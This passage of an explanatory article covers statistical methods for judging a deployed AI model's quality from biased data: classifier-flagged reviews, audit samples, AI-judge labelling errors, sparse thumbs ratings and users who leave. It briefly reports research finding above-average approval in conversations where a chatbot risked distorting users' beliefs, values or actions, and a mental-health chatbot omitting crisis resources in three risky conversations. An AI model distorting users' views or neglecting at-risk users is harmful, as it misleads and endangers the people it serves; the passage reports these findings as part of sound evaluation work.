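| Good among the flagged | 800 (40%) | 150 (30%) |
| Unflagged outputs | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Good among the unflagged | 7,200 (90%) | 8,740 (92%) |
| Good among all outputs | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| Bad outputs the classifier misses | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 760 of 1,110 (68%) |

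If reviewers read only flagged outputs, they judge 40% of the old version's flagged outputs to be good and 30% of the new version's. A dashboard based on their verdicts shows quality falling by 10 percentage points when it has risen by 8.9. The new version makes far fewer of the mistakes the classifier recognises, so the classifier flags fewer of its outputs, and those it does flag are worse on average.

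The failure rate among reviewed outputs, 60% for the old version and 70% for the new, is the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision is useful for planning reviewers' time, but you can't calculate the classifier's miss rate, the share of bad outputs it fails to flag, from these reviews because they include only flagged outputs.

### Verification bias and selective labels

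Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. Patients who test positive get a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, but most of those who test negative do not. Begg and Greenes described the resulting error as verification bias in 1983 and published a method for correcting it. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) illustrates the error with 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill. The test detects 80 of the ill patients and misses 20. If doctors verify everyone who tests positive and 10% of those who test negative, they find the 80 detected cases but only about 2 of the 20 missed ones. The test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, then appears to be 98% (80 of 82) when it is really 80%.

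Like the g-formula, the correction applies the illness rate among verified patients to everyone with the same test result. Here 2 of the 83 verified negatives are ill, which implies 20 among all 830 negatives and restores the 80%. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, verification doesn't depend on whether they are ill. Alonzo also applies it to 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound test of the heart. Sensitivity falls from 74% to 24%. But 15 of the 28 verified patients with negative tests had heart disease, which is a high share. If doctors examined those 28 because something else worried them, the remaining negatives were healthier and the test's true sensitivity is above 24%. A team reviewing AI outputs has the same problem if the only unflagged outputs it reads are ones that a colleague found suspicious.

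Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied a related difficulty in judging algorithms against human decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge grants release. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem at a small-loans company. The company's records could show whether software was right to reject a borrower whom a loan officer had approved, but they had no repayment history for applicants whom officers had refused and the software would have accepted. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the decisions of more lenient judges to observe outcomes for some of the defendants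 whom stricter judges would detain. This still leaves out anyone whom every judge would detain.

A team with a deployed model is in a better position than the court or the lender, because a reviewer can read an unflagged output months later if the team has kept it in the log. A lender can't observe whether a loan it never made would have been repaid. The exception is when a flag blocks an answer before it reaches the user. Reviewers can still grade the text, but the team can't measure the user's satisfaction with an answer the user never saw.

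### What flagged reviews establish on their own

Reweighting cannot correct the bias in the flagged-only comparison, because unflagged outputs have no chance of review. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this failure of positivity is typical of selective labels. It persists even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew.

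The reviews do set limits on each version's quality. The old version's quality would be 8% if every unflagged output were bad and 88% if every one were good. For the new version, the limits are 1.5% and 96.5%, so it could be anything from 86.5 points worse than the old version to 88.5 points better. Reading more flagged outputs won't narrow these limits. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* and stress that such limits are different from confidence intervals.

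A narrower answer needs an assumption about the outputs nobody read. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest trusting experts where they almost always agree. They tested this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, assuming that the kinds of calls staff almost never referred for investigation would not have led to a child's removal from home. The equivalent here is counting every unflagged output as good, which gives 88% for the old version and 96.5% for the new one, a gain of 8.5 points. That gain is close to the true one only because the two versions' unflagged outputs happen to be about equally good. If only 80% of the new version's unflagged outputs were good, its quality would be 77.5%, below the old version's, but the method would still give 96.5%.

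### Reading a random few of the rest

An audit sample removes the need for that assumption. Suppose the team reviews a random 90% of flagged outputs and a random 2% of unflagged ones. The weights are then 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for flagged outputs and 1/0.02 = 50 for unflagged ones.

| | Reviewed | Good, on average | Weight | Good outputs represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, flagged | 1,800 | 720 | 1.11 | 800 |
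| Old version, unflagged | 160 | 144 | 50 | 7,200 |
| New version, flagged | 450 | 135 | 1.11 | 150 |
| New version, unflagged | 190 | 174.8 | 50 | 8,740 |

The weighted totals are 8,000 and 8,890 good outputs out of 10,000, which recovers the true difference of 8.9 points. Zhang and Lu justify this weighting, and the flag here serves as their L. Their condition linking selection to the outcome holds even when users' complaints produce the flags, because the team draws outputs at random within each flag group.

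The estimate is much less precise than 2,600 reviews might suggest. Its standard error comes almost entirely from the 350 unflagged outputs:

√(0.8² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 160 + 0.95² × 0.92 × 0.08 / 190) ≈ 0.027

The standard error is 2.7 points, so a 95% interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 14 points. The 2,250 flagged reviews contribute less than 1% of the variance. Reviewing 2,600 outputs chosen at random from all outputs, 1,300 for each version, would cut the standard error to 1.4 points. Concentrating on flagged outputs makes sense if the reviews also serve another purpose, such as getting faults fixed.

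The formula assumes that the team draws exactly 160 and 190 unflagged outputs. If software instead selects each one independently with a 2% chance, the number selected varies. If the analyst then divides the weighted total by 10,000, the standard error rises to almost 9 points. Multiplying the share of good outputs in each flag group by that group's known size brings the standard error back to about 2.7 points.

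Choi and colleagues similarly found that reviewing too few answers from large groups increases error. They grouped answers from the model GPT-5.5 by its stated confidence and simulated partial reviews on a multiple-choice benchmark, where they knew every correct answer. With 200 reviews split equally among the groups, the typical error was 4.6 points. Splitting them in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.5. The model's confidence was poorly calibrated, but the estimates remained unbiased because they used confidence only to form the groups.

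*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports that experts used the same kind of design to check the human-written reference answers in a benchmark of database queries. They examined all 73 flagged questions, 40 of the 130 that had received some scrutiny but no flag, and 40 of the 305 that had never raised suspicion. Among the flagged questions, 55% had defective reference answers. The interval for the defect rate across the whole benchmark was 12% to 23%, and three quarters of the variance came from the never-suspected group.

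### When failures are rare

If failures are rare, a small audit may contain hardly any, so the classifier's estimated miss rate depends on a handful of cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through a cancer screening programme in which 40 of 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy. The scan's corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of those biopsies find cancer and 87% if only one does. The paper also re-examines a published study that reported 100% corrected sensitivity for a cervical cancer test. The study had found no missed cases, and finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

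A safety audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, had this limitation. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Ash's maker, used an AI judge to search 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The judge flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed risk in 80, including three in which the chatbot had offered no crisis resources. The paper reports a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. Among the 80 confirmed cases, the rate would be 3.8%. Neither figure includes conversations the judge missed.

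Clinicians therefore also reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from all 20,000, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Six involved risk. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in each. Finding no failures among the 600 puts an upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate across all conversations. The evidence is much weaker for conversations that involve risk, because with six cases the 95% interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

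Reviewing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases helps only to a limited extent. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed for 25 of each per benchmark, had difficulty reaching its target of 100 confirmed violations, and still had wide intervals for its scanner's sensitivity.

### Sampling by risk score at Pinterest

A classifier's score can guide the sampling more finely than a flag can. The image-sharing company Pinterest uses scores to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for more than a year. The chance p of choosing an item on each draw is proportional to

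C × (s + ε)

where C is the item's number of views that day, s is its risk score, and ε is a small positive constant that gives even the safest-looking item some chance. A language model labels each sampled item by a written policy, with Y = 1 for a violation. The estimated prevalence is

Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

with both sums taken over the sample. Between two items with equal views, one with ten times the score is about ten times as likely to enter the sample, but it counts only a tenth as much when it does.

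In three policy areas, this design found between 6 and 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone with the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so most of the evidence on accuracy comes from a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. With 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score filled a fifth of the sample with violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. This was because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights, which reduced the effective sample size to about 1% of the labels. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated classifier much worse at recognising violations, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average.

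Their prevalence estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. Some users look for prohibited content and don't report it, which is one reason to distrust a safety measure based on complaints alone.

Labelling a separate sample for every group in every A/B test would be expensive. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) instead use the daily sample to estimate how often content with each score breaks a policy, then apply those rates to all test groups. In about 300 checks, their 95% intervals contained the language model's own estimate 92% of the time. The method assumes that content with the same score breaks the policy equally often in every group. Suppose the team in the flagged-output example pooled its audit data and applied the same rates of good outputs (38% when flagged, 91% when not) to both versions. It would estimate a gain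 of 8.0 points, when the true gain is 8.9. The method would also miss a new kind of fault that left the scores unchanged.

### Errors made by automated labellers

If a labeller recognises a share r of true violations and wrongly marks a share f of harmless items, the measured prevalence is

rθ + f(1 − θ)

where θ is the true prevalence. Suppose one view in a thousand goes to a violation, and the labeller catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks only 0.1% of harmless items. Measured prevalence is then 0.09% + 0.10% = 0.19%, nearly double the truth. Missed violations lower the estimate by at most their own share, here 10%, but false alarms come from the 99.9% of views that are harmless. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts mainly to avoid false alarms.

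An analyst who knows r and f can correct the error by subtracting f from the measured prevalence and dividing the result by r − f. If f is very small, people must check many harmless items to estimate it. Those items should come from the same probability sample, because the labeller may do worse on popular or risky content than on a convenient test set. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once false alarms reach about a tenth of that figure.

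Comparisons between versions are more robust, provided the labeller makes errors at the same rates on both. Suppose an AI judge replaces the human reviewers in the flagged-output example, catching 90% of bad outputs and wrongly failing 5% of good ones. It scores the old version at 78.0% and the new one at 85.6%, so the gain shrinks to 7.6 points. But if the new version's unfamiliar style leads the judge to fail 15% of its good outputs, the new version scores 76.7% and appears worse than the old one, even though it is better. Correcting both scores with the old version's error rates widens this false deficit from 1.3 points to 1.6.

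Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a real case of this in 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that human raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 12% as toxic when they didn't contain "you" and 51% when they used it or a similar word at least four times. Deeper replies address other people more often. By Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 points with each level of reply, but by the human labels it fell by 0.12. The standard correction, which assumes the same error rates at every depth, increased the false rise to 2.02 points. The bias did not appear in chatbot dialogues, but another trait that differs between two versions of a deployed model could have the same effect. A team can guard against this by estimating the judge's error rates separately for each version, using human labels on a random sample of that version's outputs.

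Calibrating an AI judge with human labels may take more labels than it saves. Choi and colleagues compared this approach with having people grade a random sample directly. The judge required fewer human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time but would have needed four times as many human labels as direct grading. When most answers are right, a judge can reach high accuracy by accepting nearly every answer, even if it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

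### Reviewers who can see the flag

Knowing what the classifier decided can also bias reviewers' verdicts. In a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing workers a language model's suggested labels moved their answers strongly towards the suggestions. The workers felt more confident but were no faster. When the researchers scored the model against these answers, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity, from 0 to 1) rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. The tasks were subjective, so the effect may be smaller for faults that a reviewer can check, such as code that doesn't run.

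Suppose reviewers who see the flags fail a quarter of the good flagged outputs and overlook half of the faults in unflagged ones. The audit then gives an estimate of 82.0% for the old version and 92.3% for the new one, a gain of 10.3 points. The classifier appears to miss 22% of the old version's bad outputs, but it misses 40%. The sampling weights can't correct the reviewers' errors, because those errors are in the recorded outcomes.

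Putting flagged and unflagged outputs in one queue, with the flags hidden, prevents the problem. If reviewers need to see the model's assessment, they can record their own verdict first, as the annotators did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling text in several languages.

### Thresholds that differ between versions

Changing the flagging threshold can change the share of reviewed outputs that are good, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the old version has 2,000 flagged outputs, and 10% of the 500 with the highest scores are good, compared with 50% of the other 1,500. If the team raises the threshold so that reviewers see only those 500, the share of good outputs they find drops from 40% to 10%.

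The Ash audit changed its threshold between two batches of 10,000 conversations. In September it flagged a conversation if the judge did so in any of four runs, and in December it required at least three. The number of flagged conversations fell from 576 to 224. Clinicians confirmed a risk in 16% of the flagged conversations they reviewed in September and 51% in December. The December rule would have flagged 258 of the September conversations, so most of the fall in flags came from the change in threshold.

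Teams often change thresholds when they release a new version, sometimes to keep the review queue manageable. An audit sample can correct for this if the log includes each output's chance of review under the rule then in use, and if every output from both versions had a nonzero chance. When Pinterest replaces the classifier that guides its sampling, it runs the estimate with both the old and the new scores. The two estimates should agree within sampling error, because the weights correct for whichever scores determined the sample.

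## Ratings from the few users who choose to give them

A team that audits flagged outputs sets the chance of review itself, but users decide for themselves whether to press a thumbs button. For example, a user whose code runs goes back to work, while one whose code has failed for the third time presses thumbs-down. Annoyance or delight prompts the click, so selection depends on the outcome. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing not at random".

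### How many users rate, and which way they lean

Few people give ratings when rating is optional. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* that users left thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of the reports written by Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. English learners using an essay-writing tool rated about 3% of the comments they viewed, according to *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026). Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot left a heart, an optional reaction, on about 0.1% of messages.

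Users gave ratings much more often in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, where they rated 42.5% of answers about rheumatology. They were taking part in an evaluation, so they probably expected to judge the answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) doesn't report how often users rate Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but it counts the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a sample of 563,612 rated interactions.

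| System | Share rated | Positive among ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI (hearts only) | 0.1% of messages | – |
| Cider Chat | 0.6% of turns | – |
| Asta | under 2% of reports | – |
| Essay tool | about 3% of comments viewed | 92% |
| Rheumatology chatbots | 42.5% of answers | 93% |
| Claude | – | 80% |

A small group of users can supply much of this feedback. In the essay tool, 71 of the 259 students who rated anything gave about two thirds of the ratings. Some topics also attract more feedback than others. Users of Meta's chatbot give more hearts in conversations that involve recommendations, personal writing or bonding with the AI, and they often leave one as a friendly way to end a chat.

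Only 34% of ratings were positive in the production system that *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites, so button ratings aren't skewed in the same direction in every system. Written reactions seem to be negative more often than positive. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that an automatic classifier marked about 7% of turns in Cider Chat as negative and 1% as positive. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 12% dissatisfied and 5% satisfied for conversations in a public dataset. This is probably because users have to write another message to get a bad answer fixed but needn't reply to a good one. None of these percentages directly measures the model's quality, because each also depends on how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users respond.

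### What the counts leave open

Suppose a log of 1,000 interactions contains 20 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. At least two very different models could have produced it.

| | Quality 80% | Quality 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 400 |
| Share of them who rate | 2.5% | 5% |
| Thumbs up | 20 | 20 |
| Dissatisfied users | 200 | 600 |
| Share of them who rate | 15% | 5% |
| Thumbs down | 30 | 30 |

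More data would not help, since a million interactions would give the same two-to-three split under either explanation. The missing number is κ (kappa), which is how many times as likely a dissatisfied user is to rate as a satisfied one. If q is quality, then

q / (1 − q) = κ × (thumbs up / thumbs down)

With these counts, quality is 40% if κ is 1, 57% if κ is 2 and 80% if κ is 6. An analyst who assumes nothing about κ can conclude only that quality lies between 2% and 97%.

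We can't infer κ from a large majority of thumbs up either. Claude's 80% is consistent with a quality of 80% if κ is 1, 90% if dissatisfied users are 2.25 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, or 60% if satisfied users are 2.7 times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones. Sharma and colleagues also found above-average thumbs-up rates in conversations where Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users may prefer such conversations, as the researchers suggest, but the rates would also be higher if satisfied users in these conversations were unusually likely to rate.

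Two versions are easier to compare if κ is the same for both, because it cancels. The version with more thumbs up per thumbs down is then the better one, and dividing its figure by the other version's gives the ratio of their odds of satisfying a user. Epidemiologists rely on the same fact when they compare patients with healthy people sampled at a different rate. But a new version can change κ. In the first example, the version that apologised gracefully halved κ from 4 to 2, which was enough to make a worse model look better.

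### Topic weights and informed guesses

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of the networking company Cisco, tests whether a statistical model can recover quality from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They needed data whose true quality was known, so they took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each prompt and a GPT-4 score for every answer. They counted answers scoring 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true quality 62.5%, and then simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

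Software sorted the prompts by meaning into 18 topics. For each topic, the simulation drew a response rate for satisfied users between 2% and 12%, and a κ between 1 and 10. All simulated ratings were truthful.

The simplest correction they tried is topic weighting (post-stratification), as in the earlier example of coding and travel answers. Their other methods are Bayesian, which means they combine the data with a prior, a probability distribution describing which values of an unknown are plausible before anyone looks at the data.

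| Method | Assumption about who rates | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs up | No link with topic or satisfaction | 26.2% | – |
| Topic weighting | Depends on topic only | 37.9% | – |
| Bayesian topic weighting | Depends on topic only | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Bayesian, shared response rates | Depends on satisfaction, equally in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
| Bayesian, weak priors | Depends on topic and satisfaction | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
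| Bayesian, informative priors | Depends on topic and satisfaction | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

Topic weighting removed about a third of the error. Letting response rates vary with both topic and satisfaction is more realistic, but each topic then has three unknowns (quality and two response rates) and only two observed counts. The example with 20 and 30 thumbs had the same problem, which now occurs in each of the 18 topics. The informative priors make up for the missing count by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users rate and that κ is about 2.5, with a wide margin around each. The model has no informative prior on quality.

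A model's fit to the clicks is a poor guide to how accurate its estimate is. In a test of predictive fit, the model with informative priors beat Bayesian topic weighting by less than the standard error, although its estimate was off by 8 points and the estimate from topic weighting was off by 26.

Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation with weaker and stronger bias by changing the largest κ a topic could have. The table adds the median κ that each range implies. Errors are in percentage points.

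| Largest κ | Median κ | Raw share | Topic weighting | Informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

In the first row, only the topic affects who rates, and topic weighting is almost exact. The informative priors do worse there because they assume a difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users that doesn't exist. They work best in the two middle rows, where the median κ is closest to the assumed 2.5.

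The study also included 50 runs with a largest κ of 10, each with newly drawn response rates and clicks. The informative model's 95% interval contained the true quality in every run, while the interval from Bayesian topic weighting never did. But the informative model's intervals were typically 40 points wide, far too wide to tell whether a new version is 3 points better, and its estimate was too low in 45 of the 50 runs. Every run drew from the same ranges of response rates, so the test is weak evidence about products whose users behave differently.

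The simulated users also rated 16.7% of interactions, well above the 0.5% to 5% range that the paper gives for production. With fewer ratings, the estimate would depend more on the priors.

These results exclude about half of the data. The software couldn't assign 2,442 of the 5,000 prompts to a topic, and Morandi and Viswanathan dropped them, arguing that forcing isolated prompts into topics would distort the estimates. But a live model may handle unusual requests worst. If quality were 62.5% on the retained prompts and 50% on the others, overall quality would be about 56%.

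### Can an operator read the priors off a dashboard?

A chat product's dashboard shows only how many thumbs up and thumbs down arrived. It doesn't show how many users were satisfied, so the operator can't work out what share of satisfied users rated. This contradicts the paper's claim that anyone who runs a chat product can set both priors from its dashboard without grading any answers.

Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge this later in the paper and offer a shortcut, which is to assume that quality is about 50%. The response rate of satisfied users is then twice the rate of thumbs up per interaction, and κ is the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. For 20 thumbs up and 30 down, κ is 1.5, and the formula for quality gives 50%. Any other counts would give the same result, because the shortcut assumes 50% at the start. Wide priors allow the final estimate to move away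 from 50%, but the overall counts don't show which way it should move.

They reply that the assumption does little harm when true quality is between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. But the production system in their introduction has an estimated quality of 83%. κ would have to be about 9.5 to reconcile that estimate with the system's 34% positive ratings, whereas the shortcut gives 1.9. The shortcut works better in their simulation because true quality there is 62.5%, which is fairly close to 50%.

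The default priors aren't independent evidence either. The assumed 7% response rate is the mean of the simulator's 2% to 12% range, and according to the paper, it was calibrated for the simulator. It would make no sense in Cider Chat, where users rated only 0.6% of turns. If users had rated 7% of the turns that satisfied them, at most 9% of all turns could have been satisfying.

An operator could keep the default κ and reset only the response rate, but this choice greatly affects the estimate. With Claude's ratings, the default κ of 2.5 gives a quality of 91%, while the shortcut gives 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan advise trying several plausible priors and treating a large change in the answer, like this one, as a sign that the data contain too little information.

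They also expect the priors to remain valid across model versions as long as the buttons stay the same, but the model itself influences who responds. A version that closes each conversation with a warm goodbye may get more hearts even if users are no more satisfied.

### A logged signal that explains who rates

Extra information can replace the guess about κ. One possibility is a logged signal, L, that accounts for the whole connection between satisfaction and rating. Suppose that after each answer the log records whether the user's next message was a complaint. The 1,000 interactions come from a model with 80% quality:

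- Complaint: 50 users are satisfied and 150 are not. If 20% of each rate, there are 10 thumbs up and 30 down.
- No complaint: 750 users are satisfied and 50 are not. If 2% of each rate, there are 15 thumbs up and 1 down.

The raw share of thumbs up is 45%, but weighting recovers the truth:

(10/0.20 + 15/0.02) / 1,000 = 80%

This is the same reweighting as for crashes and surveys, and it requires the same conditions. The hardest condition to meet here is that satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same L are equally likely to rate. If the 50 dissatisfied users who don't complain rate 10% of the time instead of 2%, they leave 5 thumbs down, and the weighted estimate falls to 65%.

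The data from Cider Chat give little support for using sentiment in the user's next message as L, although it is a natural candidate. A third of conversations had only one user message, so they had no later message to classify. Of the roughly 200 turns with a thumbs rating, only 32 also had a message that the classifier marked as positive or negative. The classifier agreed with human labels on 75% of a sample balanced across positive, neutral and negative messages. Thumbs and sentiment tended to agree when both were present, but the written reactions can't explain most of the thumbs ratings.

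An AI judge can score every answer, even the last one in a conversation, but it may overlook the faults that annoy users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise flawed answers with and without a user's complaint. They then selected the cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the fault, and asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better.

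| | Larger model's revisions | Smaller model's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the researchers planted | 55% | 81% |
| Complaints from real conversations | 34% | 54% |

The percentages show how often the judge preferred the corrected answer. It could also declare a tie, so guessing would not score 50%. The automatic check of whether a fault had been removed agreed well with human annotators on planted faults but only weakly on real complaints, so the figures for planted faults are more reliable. In another test, a model judging other models' revisions was right 88% of the time on faults it could fix unaided and 72% of the time on faults it could fix only with the complaint. If a judge misses a fault and scores the answer the same as a sound one, users will still press thumbs-down more often on the faulty answer, and weights built from the score won't correct for that.

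Some teams measure success by users' behaviour instead of thumbs ratings. Haddad and colleagues use clicks on links to papers, which predicted better than thumbs ratings whether Asta's users came back. Every report then has an outcome, but that outcome measures clicking rather than satisfaction. Asta's question-answering tool also presents most of its content on the page, so a reader can be satisfied without clicking anything. Developers who train models on copies and clicks face a related problem.

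### Inviting a random group to rate

Another approach uses an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of rating but has no effect on satisfaction. For example, the product could invite users to rate the answer in randomly chosen interactions.

Suppose the product has 80% quality and gets 20 thumbs up and 30 down per 1,000 interactions without an invitation. That leaves 780 satisfied and 170 dissatisfied users who say nothing. In a second random group of 1,000, an invitation persuades a fifth of each kind, which adds 156 thumbs up and 34 thumbs down. Of these 190 extra ratings, 82% are positive, and so were 82% of the users who had stayed silent. The analyst can therefore estimate quality as

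(20 + 950 × 156/190) / 1,000 = 80%

If quality were 40% and everybody rated 5% of the time, the same invitation would add 76 thumbs up and 114 down, and the formula would give 40%. Random invitations can therefore distinguish between two explanations that fit the original counts equally well.

The calculation requires the following:

1. **The invitation raises the rating rate.** The analyst can check this. If it adds only a few ratings, the estimate will be very imprecise.
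2. **The invitation has no other connection with satisfaction.** Random choice prevents the product from inviting mostly happy users. The request must also leave their opinion unchanged, which may fail if a pop-up irritates people or makes them look harder for faults.
3. **The invitation persuades silent satisfied and silent dissatisfied users equally often.** No randomisation guarantees this. If it persuaded 20% of the satisfied and 40% of the dissatisfied, the estimate would be 68% instead of 80%.

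The third assumption matters because an invitation that doubled both groups' original rating rates would produce 40 thumbs up and 60 down whether quality was 80% or 40%, so the experiment would add no information about quality. An instrument alone is not sufficient, and Robins and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, work out in general which further conditions make the outcome's distribution recoverable.

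The second assumption is more likely to hold in medicine than in a chat product. *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random* (2025) uses a household survey in Botswana that assigned interviewers at random and in which 17% of people refused an HIV test. An interviewer's characteristics may affect whether someone agrees to a test, but can hardly affect whether that person has HIV. A user's satisfaction is easier to change, and paying for a rating might increase it. *Difference-in-differences Design with Outcomes Missing Not at Random* (2024) considers a randomised incentive for studies of change over time. Its method assumes that the incentive affects who responds and that the observed outcome follows the same trend with and without the incentive.

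Analysts who reject the third assumption can still calculate limits on quality. In the invited group, with 176 thumbs up and 64 down, quality lies between 17.6% and 93.6%, compared with 2% and 97% in the group without invitations. The rheumatology chatbots had a high response rate, so the share of answers that users would have liked lies between 39% and 97%. Narrower limits require answers from more of the silent users, which usually means following up with them.

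Inviting a random group can also support a more limited comparison, among people who would respond if invited. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), which reports a randomised experiment, sets out conditions for estimating a treatment's effect in this group. Both the treatment and the invitations must be random, given the logged pre-treatment variables, and the treatment must not change who would respond. A team could use this method to compare two versions of a model, but the result would not cover users who ignore every invitation. It would also be wrong if one version changed who responded, for example by annoying users so much that they answered when they otherwise would not have.

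### A variable that affects only satisfaction

A variable of the opposite kind can also work, one that predicts satisfaction but doesn't affect the chance of rating among equally satisfied users. *Verifiable identification condition for nonignorable nonresponse data with categorical instrumental variables* (2023) uses patients' sex this way in an HIV trial that recorded the outcome, a count of immune cells, for only 60% of patients. The reasoning is that sex affects the count but has little effect on whether a patient's result is missing.

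The difficulty of a request might play this part for a deployed model. Suppose 2,000 easy requests produce 45 thumbs up and 30 down, and 2,000 hard ones produce 25 up and 150 down. If satisfied users rate at the same rate r₊ in both groups, and dissatisfied users at the same rate r₋, then

45/r₊ + 30/r₋ = 2,000

25/r₊ + 150/r₋ = 2,000

The only solution is r₊ = 2.5% and r₋ = 15%, so quality is 90% on easy requests and 50% on hard ones. This estimate requires no invitation or prior, but it depends heavily on the response rates being the same for easy and hard requests. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, the model with shared response rates similarly assumes that the rates are the same across topics. The simulated rates differed, and the model overestimated quality by 22 points, with a 95% interval less than 3 points wide.

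## Users who stop using the model and raters who change over time

Users who leave give no more ratings, and the model's behaviour may be why they left. The developer can still ask for feedback from users who stay but never rate. Han and colleagues studied whether people's first-day reactions to Meta's chatbot predicted who would still be active between days 8 and 14. A thumbs-down ratio 10 points higher was associated with 7% lower odds of staying, while the same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 8% higher odds for hearts. These are correlations, but they make it hard to assume that satisfied and dissatisfied users leave equally often.

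Users who stay can also change how they rate. After a year of using better models, they may reject answers that once pleased them, so ratings can fall even if the same people are rating the same model.

### Uncollected opinions and outcomes that don't exist

Suppose a user tries a new version for a week and cancels. She has an opinion of that week's answers even if nobody asks for it, but no opinion of week eight's answers, because she never received any. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) calls an outcome censored if it exists but nobody recorded it, and truncated if it is undefined.

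The name "truncation by death" comes from medicine, where a patient who dies within a year has no quality of life at two years. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives other examples, including the final test scores of students who drop out and the wages of people without jobs. Reweighting can correct for opinions that exist but weren't collected, if the weights account for why people left. When the outcome doesn't exist, the analyst has to estimate a different quantity.

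### Casual and expert users

In a hypothetical A/B test, each version has 2,000 users, half of them casual and half expert. The team wants to know how many were satisfied with their first month, but its survey reaches only people who still use the product.

| | Casual users | Expert users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: still there | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) | 1,600 (80%) |
| Old version: satisfied among them | 560 (70%) | 480 (60%) | 1,040 (65.0%) |
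| New version: still there | 900 (90%) | 300 (30%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| New version: satisfied among them | 675 (75%) | 120 (40%) | 795 (66.3%) |

Among those who stayed, the new version looks slightly better, at 66.3% against 65.0%. But it drove away most of the experts, who liked it least. If the experts who left were as satisfied as the experts who stayed, and likewise for casual users, weighting each group by its chance of staying gives

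(675/0.9 + 120/0.3) / 2,000 = 57.5%

for the new version. The old version's figure remains 65.0%, because it kept both types equally often. The new version is therefore 7.5 points worse.

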